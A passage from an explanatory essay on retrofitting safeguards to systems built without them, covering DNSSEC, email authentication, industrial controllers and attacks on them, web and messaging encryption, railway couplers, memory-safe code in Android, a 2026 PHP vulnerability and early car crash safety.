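Software makers jointly released a fix in July 2008. Resolvers began to send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of some 64,000 numbered channels on the machine, so the attacker also had to guess the port. The chance of success in the same 1,000 rounds fell to about 1 in 42,000. Each resolver's operator could install the fix without waiting for others and benefit immediately.

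The more thorough remedy was already 11 years old. DNSSEC, first standardised in 1997, adds signatures to the replies, so that guessing numbers no longer helps. Each level of the system vouches for the key of the level below: the root for .com, and .com for example.com. The chain needs a signed root to start from, and the root's operators did not sign it until 2010, after engineers had substantially rewritten the standard.

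Like RPKI, DNSSEC needs both signing and checking, but here signing lags. CircleID quotes 2025 figures of 36 percent for checking and 7 percent for signed domains. Checking is ahead because a few large resolvers do it for many users, who don't need to know about it, while signing requires millions of separate domain owners to act. If the two were independent and all names equally popular, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5 percent of lookups.

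Financial incentives seem to encourage owners to sign their domain names. APNIC Labs reported in 2023 that owners had signed 4.3 percent of .com names, compared with about 60 percent of names in the Dutch domain .nl, which had such incentives. Automation would help too, but .com cannot use it without the approval of ICANN, the body that oversees domain names. This restriction matters a good deal because .com has 159.4 million names, 42 percent of the world's total, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). Osterweil (2026) found that the number of records linking a signed name to the level above grew by 795,410 in the five months to February 2026, equivalent to about half a percent of the names in .com.

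### Email

Under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) of 1982, the sending computer supplies the sender's address and the receiving computer accepts it without checking. Anybody can write any address, as with the return address on an envelope.

At first the network's managers could deal with abuse personally. When a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation sent the first spam to hundreds of users in 1978, the Pentagon official in charge replied in capital letters that it was a flagrant violation of the rules. A reprimand like this works if the sender has given a real name and the official has some power over them. By 2002 the Klez worm was mailing itself around the world, using addresses it had collected from infected computers as the sender, so people received angry complaints about messages their machines had never sent.

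Engineers added three safeguards over the following decade, all of which publish their records in the DNS:

- With SPF, a domain's owner lists the computers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending system signs each message, and anyone can look up the key needed to check the signature.
- With DMARC, the owner tells receivers what to do with a message if neither check matches the sender the reader sees.

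For years email had the same problem as routing. Receivers could not reject unauthenticated mail because so much of it was genuine, and senders had little reason to authenticate mail that arrived anyway.

A few very large email providers ended the stalemate. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require all three safeguards from bulk senders, which for Google meant anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer mail services. A shop now had an immediate reason to set up its records, because its newsletters could otherwise end up in spam folders, so the senders who had to do the work also benefited from it. The rules succeeded where decades of encouragement hadn't, partly because so many people now keep their mail with these three companies. That concentration is far from what Clark meant by distributed management.

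Email authentication also offers limited protection because it verifies only the domain a message came from. A fraudster can register a domain and sign every message correctly.

### Could the internet have started with authentication?

Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, considered requiring encryption in the 1970s. Encryption would have hidden messages from eavesdroppers and made it easier to tell who had sent them. Timberg reports that they gave up towards the end of the decade because encryption needed a lot of computing power and probably expensive new hardware, nobody knew a safe way to distribute the keys, and the National Security Agency did not want strong encryption on public networks.

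Cerf has described the decision in different ways. In remarks summarised in Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, he said he had seen suitable tools in a classified project but could not share them with his colleagues. In an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he said that after five years of work he wanted to get the network built and did not want to stop to add cryptography. He called security "retrofittable". He told Timberg he still wished they had been able to build encryption in.

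According to Clark's commentary, the internet's designers rejected variable-length addresses in the mid-1970s because routers of the day would have struggled to read them fast enough, even though such addresses would have made the internet last longer without modification. If computing power was that limited, encrypting every packet would have been impractical for most users in 1980. Signing route announcements would have taken far less computation, since a router handles many more packets than announcements, but it would still have required a trusted body to issue keys to every network.

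That requirement might have slowed the internet's growth more than the extra computing would have. A new network needed permission from only one neighbour to join. The cryptographer Matthew Green doubts that the internet would have succeeded as it did with compulsory encryption, and says of the designers, "I think they made the right call." Timberg mentions that a simpler network might have won instead. Authentication also introduces failures of its own. Kentik describes how a mistake in North Korea's RPKI records took the country's small internet offline, and Goldberg points out that a court could order a registry to take somebody else offline.

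Defenders of openness can also point out that BGP has lasted for more than thirty years without much security and has "thrived", in the words of APNIC's report on the July 2026 meeting. This is good evidence that BGP could survive without authentication, but weaker evidence that openness required leaving it out, because letting anyone join a network is different from letting anyone claim to own YouTube's addresses.

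A change would have been easy to impose only once, on January 1, 1983, when every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's main predecessor, had to switch to TCP/IP. One agency was paying for the network and could insist on the switch. This is a case of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time of the Morris worm the need for security was obvious but no one could order such a change.

Leaving authentication out was therefore fairly defensible for TCP/IP and SMTP, but less so for BGP, whose first version appeared in 1989, the year after the Morris worm. The long delay that followed is harder to excuse, because internet providers had been using simple lists of their customers' addresses since the late 1990s. In 2008, PCCW could have kept YouTube online with one such list and no cryptography.

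## Industrial control systems built for isolation and later connected

Power grids, factories and waterworks also depend on protocols that don't check who is sending a command. Their designers had a better excuse for this than the designers of BGP, because an industrial protocol of the 1970s connected one company's machines over a cable on its own site, while BGP had to connect organisations that barely knew one another.

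Engineers carefully protected industrial control systems against accidents but gave them almost no protection against intruders. That was reasonable until owners connected the equipment to office networks and the internet. Safety measures built into a design can become inadequate when the system's surroundings no longer match what the designers assumed, even if the design hasn't changed.

### What a controller does

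A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program, and sets its motors and valves. In a waterworks, it might start a pump when the water in a tower falls below 4 metres, stop the pump at 9 metres, and sound an alarm at 9.5 metres.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the usual layout of a plant as a stack of levels. From bottom to top, these are the sensors and pumps, the controllers, the screens where operators watch the process and send commands, and the systems that schedule work for the whole site.

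Modbus, which the American company Modicon published in 1979, is one of the protocols that carry the commands. On the original cable, a message contains the receiving device's number, a code for the action, the data, and a 16-bit checksum calculated from the rest. The controller repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs. A randomly scrambled message has only about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. But a person who writes a false message can calculate the right checksum, because the formula is public and involves no secret, and the controller then carries out the command. DNP3, a protocol from the 1990s that many North American power and water utilities use, originally had the same weakness.

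The checksum shows that the designers' concern was electrical noise. That was a sensible threat model in 1979, because anyone who could reach the cable was already inside the fence and could have turned the valve by hand. Cryptography would also have strained the slow processors of the day and added another thing that could fail.

### How the fence came down

Owners connected their plants so that suppliers could diagnose faults without sending an engineer, managers could see production figures as they came in, and utilities could monitor remote pumping stations without staffing them. Each connection was useful and looked like a small change.

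In 1999 Modbus gained a version for ordinary computer networks, which carried the same commands and still did not check who had sent them. The missing check is harder to defend here than in the original, because the new version came 11 years after the Morris worm and made it much easier to connect controllers to other computers. This was probably also the cheapest time to add authentication, since owners who wanted the new version had to install new equipment anyway.

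Authentication might have helped for a while if it had been added in 1979, but the US encryption standard of the time used keys so short that a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days in 1998. A controller with a 1979 cipher built permanently into it would also have needed a retrofit. Being able to replace the authentication method later would have been more useful than the method itself, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

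### What the attacks showed

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. The demonstration, known as the Aurora test, showed that false commands could destroy machinery as well as data. Because the researchers had the owner's cooperation, the test did not show how easily an outsider could do the same.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had no direct internet connection, and the worm probably arrived on a removable drive. Operators saw normal readings while the machines were failing. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) explains that the older Siemens controllers had no built-in authentication and accepted false instructions sent through trusted programming sessions. Isolation therefore gave less protection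 than it appeared to, at least against an attacker with the resources of a state.

In December 2015, intruders reached the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine through the companies' office networks, without having to cross an air gap. They used the operators' control software to cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Crews restored the power by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. A year later, a program called Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by sending commands in the protocols the grid's equipment used. In both attacks, the equipment worked as designed but carried out commands from intruders.

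The 2017 Triton attack went furthest, reaching the separate safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That system's only job was to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The intruders tried to change its program, but a fault during the attempt triggered a shutdown. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

Engineers keep the safety system separate so that one breakdown can't disable everything. Suppose the ordinary controls fail dangerously once in 10 years, and the safety system fails to respond once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The expected rate of accidents is

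0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or one in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. An intruder who can disable the safety system and then disturb the process makes them happen together, and the figure of 10,000 years no longer means anything.

The accident protection still had some value, since the system shut down safely when the fault occurred. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

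### Flaws that were design choices

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of 10 manufacturers' operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, summarised the result as 56 vulnerabilities caused by "insecure-by-design practices". The manufacturers had designed products with a basic protection missing or weak, whereas an ordinary software flaw is a mistake, such as forgetting to check the length of an input.

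Nine of the 56 flaws Forescout found came from protocols with no authentication. It also found many broken authentication schemes, so some manufacturers had tried to fix the problem but had done it badly. None of the systems it analysed could check a signature on a new control program. Keeping proprietary protocols secret offered little protection either, because one person needed only between a day and two weeks to work one out.

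The study also casts doubt on security certification. About 74 percent of the affected product families had some kind of security certification, partly because evaluators had concentrated on whether features worked. Forescout sells software that monitors this kind of equipment, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but CISA issued its own advisories on the flaws. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* later counted 61 flaws from 13 manufacturers.

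Public vulnerability catalogues had often left out such weaknesses because they were part of the design. An owner could patch every listed vulnerability and still have a controller that accepted commands from anyone.

### Why repair takes decades

Control hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino. Suppose every unit lasts 25 years and owners replace 4 percent of them each year. Even if all equipment sold from today could authenticate commands, more than half of the equipment in use would still be unable to do so after 12 years.

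Old equipment is also hard to patch. Installing a patch can require a restart, and a refinery may stop for maintenance only once every few years. Rodda and Mavroudis found devices with critical flaws still unpatched years after disclosure, and they suspect that owners fear interrupting the process. Changing a certified safety system may also require engineers to repeat part of the assessment, since new software can introduce faults.

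Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes what operators in five sectors told CISA for a guide published in February 2026. Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but upgrading a component to use one can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes plus a licence fee.

Time is another constraint. Some protective messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds. If a message takes 1 millisecond to travel, and old processors need 1.5 milliseconds to sign it and another 1.5 to check the signature, the total is 4 milliseconds and the protection acts too late.

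Operators also worried that an expired certificate, the digital document used to verify a device's key, could cause the system to drop a critical safety message. An office worker whose certificate has expired can phone the help desk, but a controller that rejects a genuine shutdown command because of an expired certificate may turn a minor fault into an accident. Some operators therefore considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later, which seems a fair compromise while they learn to manage the certificates.

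Partial deployment is less of an obstacle for plant owners than it was for internet routing, because the same company often owns both ends of the cable. Adoption has still been slow for two decades, which shows how much cost and fear of disruption can delay a repair even when few outside organizations have to cooperate.

### Putting the fence back

Most owners have tried to restore the isolation instead of changing the controllers. Segmentation divides a plant's network with firewalls, so that someone who breaks into the office network can't reach the machinery directly. Rodda and Mavroudis call this a "walled garden" and consider it pragmatic, because changing the equipment may be prohibitively expensive. But the devices have no defences of their own against an intruder who gets past the firewalls.

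A gateway goes a little further by authenticating the sender, but it then passes the message to the controller in the old, unprotected format, so the controller still can't verify what arrives over the last stretch of cable.

DNP3 Secure Authentication adds authentication to the protocol itself. When a device receives a critical command, it can reply with a new random number. The sender must then return a code calculated from that number, the command and a secret key. An eavesdropper who has recorded an earlier exchange can't reuse it, because the number will be different next time. Umbelino reports that deployment remains slow and that most utilities still run DNP3 without authentication. Adoption of the secure version of Modbus is also very low.

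Part of the reluctance comes from a misunderstanding. Many of the operators CISA interviewed assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. But signing a message proves who sent it and leaves it readable, so CISA recommends signing widely and encrypting only where secrecy matters.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards, covers the whole plant. It requires owners to divide their equipment into zones, control the links between zones, and choose a level of protection for each. The four levels protect against increasingly capable threats, from accidental misuse to a specialist team with large resources. Owners therefore have to state a threat model that includes intruders, which the original designers never had to do.

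### Exposed controllers in 2026

Anyone can reach many industrial controllers over the internet. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 devices exposed this way, and Umbelino counted about 180,000 in a typical month of 2025. These totals differ mainly because researchers search for different protocols and count in different ways. Counts of exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States, published within days of each other, ranged from about 1,512 to 4,148, according to WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026).

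Trends within a single count are more useful, but they differ. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, 4 percent more than in 2024. Forescout (2026) found that the number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell by 47 percent between March 2020 and June 2026. Rockwell had repeatedly told customers to disconnect them, so warnings may do some good.

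The remaining ones are enough to cause trouble. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies and departments, reports that intruders altered programs on American controllers and disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic. Equipment could then enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. The agencies advised owners to turn the physical key switch to "run", a precaution not taken at the plant attacked by Triton.

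In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 exposed U.S. water systems, according to a CISA count reported in eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). Not all of the systems were breached, and the government has not publicly named a culprit. Attackers locked some operators out of their controllers. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and loss of pressure. Forescout noted that attackers could have caused the publicly described effects without exploiting any known vulnerability. One of the two controller families involved went out of production in 2022 and will probably get no more patches.

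SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the most common target was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA warned that suppliers and contractors had installed some modems that might not appear in a utility's records. Outsiders who find an exposed system can't easily warn its owner, because about 70 percent of the exposed systems that Censys sees are on consumer and mobile networks, where a researcher may be able to identify only the telephone company.

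Attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covers an August advisory that attackers were using AI to write scripts against exposed Siemens controllers. The assumption that few people have the skill to attack a plant can stop being true, just as the assumption that plants were isolated did.

### An assumption nobody had to check

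A controller from 1979 had no equivalent of the microwave oven's interlock monitor, so it could not detect that it had been connected to the internet. Its safety depended on isolation, but a contractor fitting a modem at a pumping station could easily see the modem as just a convenience. If the designers had written down the need for isolation, or owners had repeated their hazard analysis before each new connection, someone would at least have had a reason to object.

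AI developers face a similar difficulty when they test a model in a chat window and customers then connect it to email or payment systems. The test results may still hold for the chat window but may not hold for the connected model.

Regulators can also keep assuming that systems are isolated after they have been connected. *Digital Assurance Brief #1* points out that North American grid security rules cover equipment inside a facility's perimeter but leave the links between control centres and substations largely unregulated. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other US departments published a guide to the opposite approach, zero trust, in which a device does not accept a command merely because it came from inside the network.

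## Safeguards that spread quickly after mass use

Some retrofits have spread much faster than those to controllers and routing protocols. The encrypted share of web page loads rose from under a third to about four-fifths in roughly five years, and WhatsApp extended encryption to a billion people in 17 months. These cases support deploying first and repairing later, but most of them relied on something an earlier designer had put in place, such as a browser that could encrypt or an app that could update itself.

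### Web encryption

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages as readable text, so anyone on the path between a visitor and a site can read or alter them. In 1995 the browser maker Netscape released a way to encrypt the connection. HTTPS, the encrypted version, also requires the site to present a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the site's key belongs to the name in the address bar.

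Banks and shops adopted HTTPS early, but most other sites didn't. An owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it before it expired. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) adds that the business model also had problems, and that people wondered why browsers trusted some certificate authorities.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in late 2015, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server requests a certificate for a domain. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token, the program publishes it at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it. This shows that the requester controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The program renews the certificate the same way every couple of months, and the owner doesn't have to do anything.

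*A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that 39 percent of page loads used encryption when Let's Encrypt started. Willison (2025) dates that figure to the start of 2016 and notes that it comes from Firefox users. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, reports a rise from below 30 percent to around 80 percent worldwide in about five years. The worldwide share has stayed around 80 percent since, although the share in the United States is close to 95 percent.

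Other counts are higher. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6 percent of requests from people and 87.8 percent of requests from bots use HTTPS. It explains that published figures differ because some count websites, some count page loads and some count requests.

Browser warnings also pushed websites to encrypt. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for a password, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Site owners who didn't encrypt now risked losing visitors, and free certificates had removed price as an excuse. The effects of the warnings and the free certificates are hard to separate, and Aas doesn't attribute the whole change to Let's Encrypt.

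Visitors didn't have to do anything, because their browsers had supported encryption for 20 years. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain names, had no such push, because browsers don't warn anyone about an unsigned name and its owner has little to lose by leaving it unsigned.

### Remote logins and private messages

Administrators once controlled distant computers through Telnet, a protocol from 1969 that sends everything as plain text, including the password. In 1995 somebody eavesdropped on the Helsinki University of Technology's network and collected passwords. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher there, wrote an encrypted replacement called SSH and gave it away. It had about 20,000 users by the end of the year and an estimated 2 million by 2000.

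An organisation could install SSH on its own machines and protect its passwords the same day, whatever the rest of the internet did. It could also keep Telnet running until everyone had switched. The retrofit worked less well where no administrator was paying attention. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers, largely by logging in through Telnet with factory passwords.

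WhatsApp made a bigger change with even less effort from its users. In November 2014 it began adding end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone encrypts a message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company can't read it. On April 5, 2016, WhatsApp announced that all of its billion users had this protection, provided they had the latest version of the app. Nearly all users had gained it within 17 months, most without having to know what encryption was.

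WhatsApp wrote the app, ran the servers and could stop old versions from connecting. But end-to-end encryption did not cover message backups on Apple's or Google's servers until 2021, when WhatsApp offered it as an option.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the method that browsers and websites have long used to agree on a secret key. Nobody is known to have one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Engineers have therefore added a second method that should resist quantum computers, and this retrofit has spread before any known attack of this kind.

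Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, switched the new method on by default in October 2022, and browser updates then drove its adoption, according to Heise's *Cloudflare Report*. The method protected 29 percent of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and 52 percent by the end of that year (Cloudflare, 2025). With bots included, the share rose from 32.0 percent of requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.3 percent a year later (TechnologyChecker, *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026).

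These figures probably flatter the web as a whole. A connection gets the protection only if both ends support it, and Cloudflare has already upgraded its own end, so its statistics mostly measure browsers and other visiting software. If the same 57 percent of requests went to a group of servers of which 40 percent had upgraded, the protected share would be

0.57 × 0.40 ≈ 0.23

The speed owes a lot to a decision in the 1990s to have the browser list the methods it supports at the start of each connection and the server pick one that both know. An old browser can therefore still reach a new server, and engineers can add a method without replacing the protocol. This is an example of Collingridge's corrigibility, because Netscape's engineers only had to foresee that people might one day want a different cipher, not that quantum computers might be developed.

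Certificates are moving to post-quantum signatures much more slowly, because certificate authorities must also take part and the new signatures are larger. This delay does less harm, since an attacker can't impersonate a website in a conversation that has already ended. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, an executive order sets a 2030 deadline for migration, and Cloudflare is aiming for 2029.

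### Railway couplers and air brakes

American railways retrofitted more than a million cars in the 1890s without any of these advantages. To join two cars with the old link-and-pin coupler, a brakeman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin. Many brakemen lost fingers or hands, and some were crushed. To slow a freight train, they climbed onto the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one.

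Both remedies were about twenty years old by then. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locks when two cars meet, like the fingers of two hooked hands. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, from 1872, uses a pipe of compressed air that runs along the train. Each car's brakes come on when the pressure in the pipe drops, so a train that breaks in two stops automatically.

The railways had reasons to wait. They exchanged cars with one another, so a railway that bought good couplers would often haul other companies' bad ones. One car without an air pipe cut off the air brakes on every car behind it, a weakness similar to that of BGPsec, the system of signatures for whole internet routes. The railways also paid for the equipment, while much of the benefit went to brakemen, who could rarely win compensation for injuries in court.

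The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers on cars used in interstate traffic, and enough air-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. The deadline was January 1898, but regulators extended it into 1900. Roughly one car in ten had automatic couplers in 1890, and more than nine in ten had them by 1900.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, counted more than 400 workers killed while coupling cars in the year to June 1893 and fewer than 200 in the year to June 1902. The workforce grew by about a third over that period, so the risk per worker fell by more than 60 percent. The couplers made coupling safer, but the total number of railway workers killed each year did not fall, because traffic was growing and the law did little about collisions or men struck by trains.

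Designers had also planned for the changeover by giving Janney-type couplers of the period a slot and a hole for the old link and pin, so new cars could run with old ones. This kept brakemen working between the cars for several more years, but railways did not have to convert every car at once.

### Conditions for a fast retrofit

The table compares these cases with BGPsec, which has not spread.

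| Retrofit | Who must act before an adopter is safer | Does the adopter benefit at once? | Does the old version still work? | Cost to the adopter | Who can compel laggards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | The site's owner | Yes | Yes | Near zero since 2015 | Browser makers, through warnings |
| SSH | One organisation | Yes | Yes | Near zero | Its administrators |
| WhatsApp encryption | One company | Yes | For a time | Near zero for users | WhatsApp |
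| Quantum-resistant keys | Browser maker and web host | Yes, if someone is recording | Yes | Near zero | Governments, in part |
| Couplers and brakes | Many railways | Partly | Yes, awkwardly | High | Congress |
| BGPsec | Every network on the route | No | Yes | High | Nobody |

The first condition is that adopters don't have to wait for many others. The total number of adopters matters much less. Millions of site owners had to install certificates, but each could do so without waiting for another. BGPsec does not meet this condition, even though it involves far fewer organisations.

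Compatibility with the old version seems necessary for a gradual change, but it isn't enough, since BGPsec has it too and hasn't spread widely. It can even slow the change by making it easy to keep using the old version, which is why Chrome's warnings helped.

The railways show that a legal requirement can get a safeguard adopted despite high costs and weak incentives. Adoption took seven years, and the requirement was possible because one Congress had authority over nearly all interstate traffic. Six cases, five of them picked because they succeeded, can't establish which conditions are necessary, but they suggest what to look for when somebody promises to add a safeguard later.

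### Writing the new parts safely

Engineers who can't replace an old system can still stop adding to its defects. Google has tried this with Android, its phone operating system, which contains a lot of C and C++ code. These languages let a program read or write memory outside the area it is supposed to use, or memory it has already released. An attacker may be able to exploit such a mistake to take control of the device. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs, and further checks stop others while it runs.

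Google began writing much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code alone. ThreatDown reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years. In 2025 the share dropped below 20 percent for the first time, according to Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android security at Google.

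Vulnerabilities fell so far even though the old code was still there because most of them are in new or recently changed code, since programmers keep finding and fixing mistakes in the code they leave in place. Google's engineers estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Suppose an operating system contains 1,000 memory errors, and its developers fix a fifth of the remaining ones each year. If they also add 200 new ones a year, the total stays at 1,000 forever. If they add none, the number left after six years is

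1,000 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 262

The repair work is no faster in the second case. The developers have only stopped undoing it.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Differences in what the code does and how long people have been testing it may explain part of this gap, but a factor of 1,000 is large enough that a substantial gap would remain after correcting for them. Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to perform operations the compiler can't check. The Hacker News (2025) describes a memory error in unsafe Rust code for reading images, which could have let an attacker run code on the device. Google fixed it before any public release and found that Android's memory allocator would have blocked the attack anyway.

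This middle approach offers some comfort to people who want safety built in but are starting late. It works because old code can run alongside safe new code, and because old mistakes become rarer with time. The mistakes that remain can be very old, though, as PHP users learned in October 2026.

### The PHP emergency

About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language whose core is written in C. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that if a request ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment, PHP left some internal data half-built and later treated it as valid. An attacker who caused this failure on purpose could, under the right conditions, run code on the server without logging in. A related flaw let one request use memory that belonged to an earlier one.

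A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a different issue found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback. One might break existing programs, another might make servers easier to crash, and another would require changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

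AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif had shown that an attacker could exploit it. The repair became the top priority, and the team released it 71 days later, on October 21. AI helped more by proving that the flaw was dangerous than by discovering it, and that proof made the drawbacks of a repair much easier to accept.

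The team had arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before the public release (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). But word leaked on October 20, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Mass activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

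The expected wave of break-ins did not come. Whittaker credits the early fixes, and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The security researcher James Pavur tested this by putting the key to $500 of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and inviting the public to take it. One person succeeded, out of the tens of thousands he estimates tried, in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026). Pavur concluded that the flaw was exploitable in practice, but that unskilled attackers with AI could "not yet" exploit it. A prize of $500 may not have attracted the best attackers, so the result is better evidence about amateurs than about criminal gangs or states.

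The repair was also incomplete. Cran found in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (2026) that 73.5 percent of the PHP services that disclose their version were running 8.1 or older, for which PHP issued source code changes but no finished release. Some of these servers may have received a fix from their supplier that left the version number unchanged, so the vulnerable share was probably smaller. Arghire reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete October fix.

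### Whether AI makes retrofitting cheaper

AI has made it easier to find flaws and show which ones matter, and it helps with tedious work that nobody had time for. Barron (2026) notes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that many of the reports now reaching PHP don't describe vulnerabilities but still lead to useful hardening, which prevents later reports.

Someone has to read every vulnerability report, however. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. The PHP Foundation hired extra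 help in 2026, partly with grant money, but most of the projects that the web depends on have no such foundation.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In July 2026, attacks began about 90 minutes after the release of an emergency fix for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). If owners update half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, the share still vulnerable after *t* weeks is 0.5ᵗ. Attackers who need two weeks to turn a patch into an attack would find 25 percent of the servers still vulnerable, while those who need 90 minutes would find more than 99 percent.

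WordPress could push the update to many sites automatically. Even so, Falcon Internet, a hosting firm, reports that about 18 percent of the affected sites one security company checked were still unpatched in mid-August. Some had automatic updates switched off, and on others the update had failed unnoticed.

AI therefore seems to make retrofits easier for owners who can install them within hours, and to make delay more dangerous for everyone else. A refinery that restarts its controllers once every few years benefits little from a patch that took only an afternoon to write, and its attackers can use the same AI tools.

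## Why crash protection reached cars decades late

Cars, like refinery controllers, stay in use for years, so a safeguard fitted only to new ones spreads slowly. But the longest delay in car safety came before new cars had to have any safeguards. Ford began building cars on a moving assembly line in 1913, and the first federal safety standards for new American cars took effect in 1968. For about the first half of those 55 years, hardly anyone understood how crashes injured people. Researchers understood it fairly well after that, but most carmakers did little about it.

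Only the first half supports the case for waiting, because engineers can't design protection against an injury nobody understands.

The vehicle counts and death rates below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table published by the Federal Highway Administration.

| Year | Event | Registered US vehicles (millions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Ford starts its moving assembly line | 1.3 | 39.80 |
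| 1942 | Hugh DeHaven publishes his study of falls | 33.0 | 10.07 |
| 1956 | Ford offers a safety package | 65.1 | 6.05 |
| 1959 | Volvo introduces the three-point belt | 71.4 | 5.17 |
| 1966 | Congress passes the safety act | 93.9 | 5.50 |
| 1968 | New cars must have seat belts | 100.9 | 5.29 |
| 1998 | New cars must have front airbags | 211.6 | 1.58 |

Congress acted on car safety when the country already had 93 registered vehicles for every 100 licensed drivers. The safety standard for microwave ovens, by contrast, took effect when fewer than one American family in twenty owned one.

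### Blaming the driver

For decades, most people who worked on road safety tried to prevent crashes by changing how people drove. They campaigned for licences, traffic police and better manners, and joked that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". Their approach seemed to work, since the death rate per mile fell by 87 percent between 1913 and 1959 even though cars had almost no crash protection.

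A crash consists of two collisions. The car hits something, and a moment later the occupant hits the inside of the car. Drivers cause most crashes, but the car's design has a large effect on how much harm the second collision does.

Much of that effect comes from the stopping distance. A body that slows from speed *v* to rest over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of

a = v² / 2d

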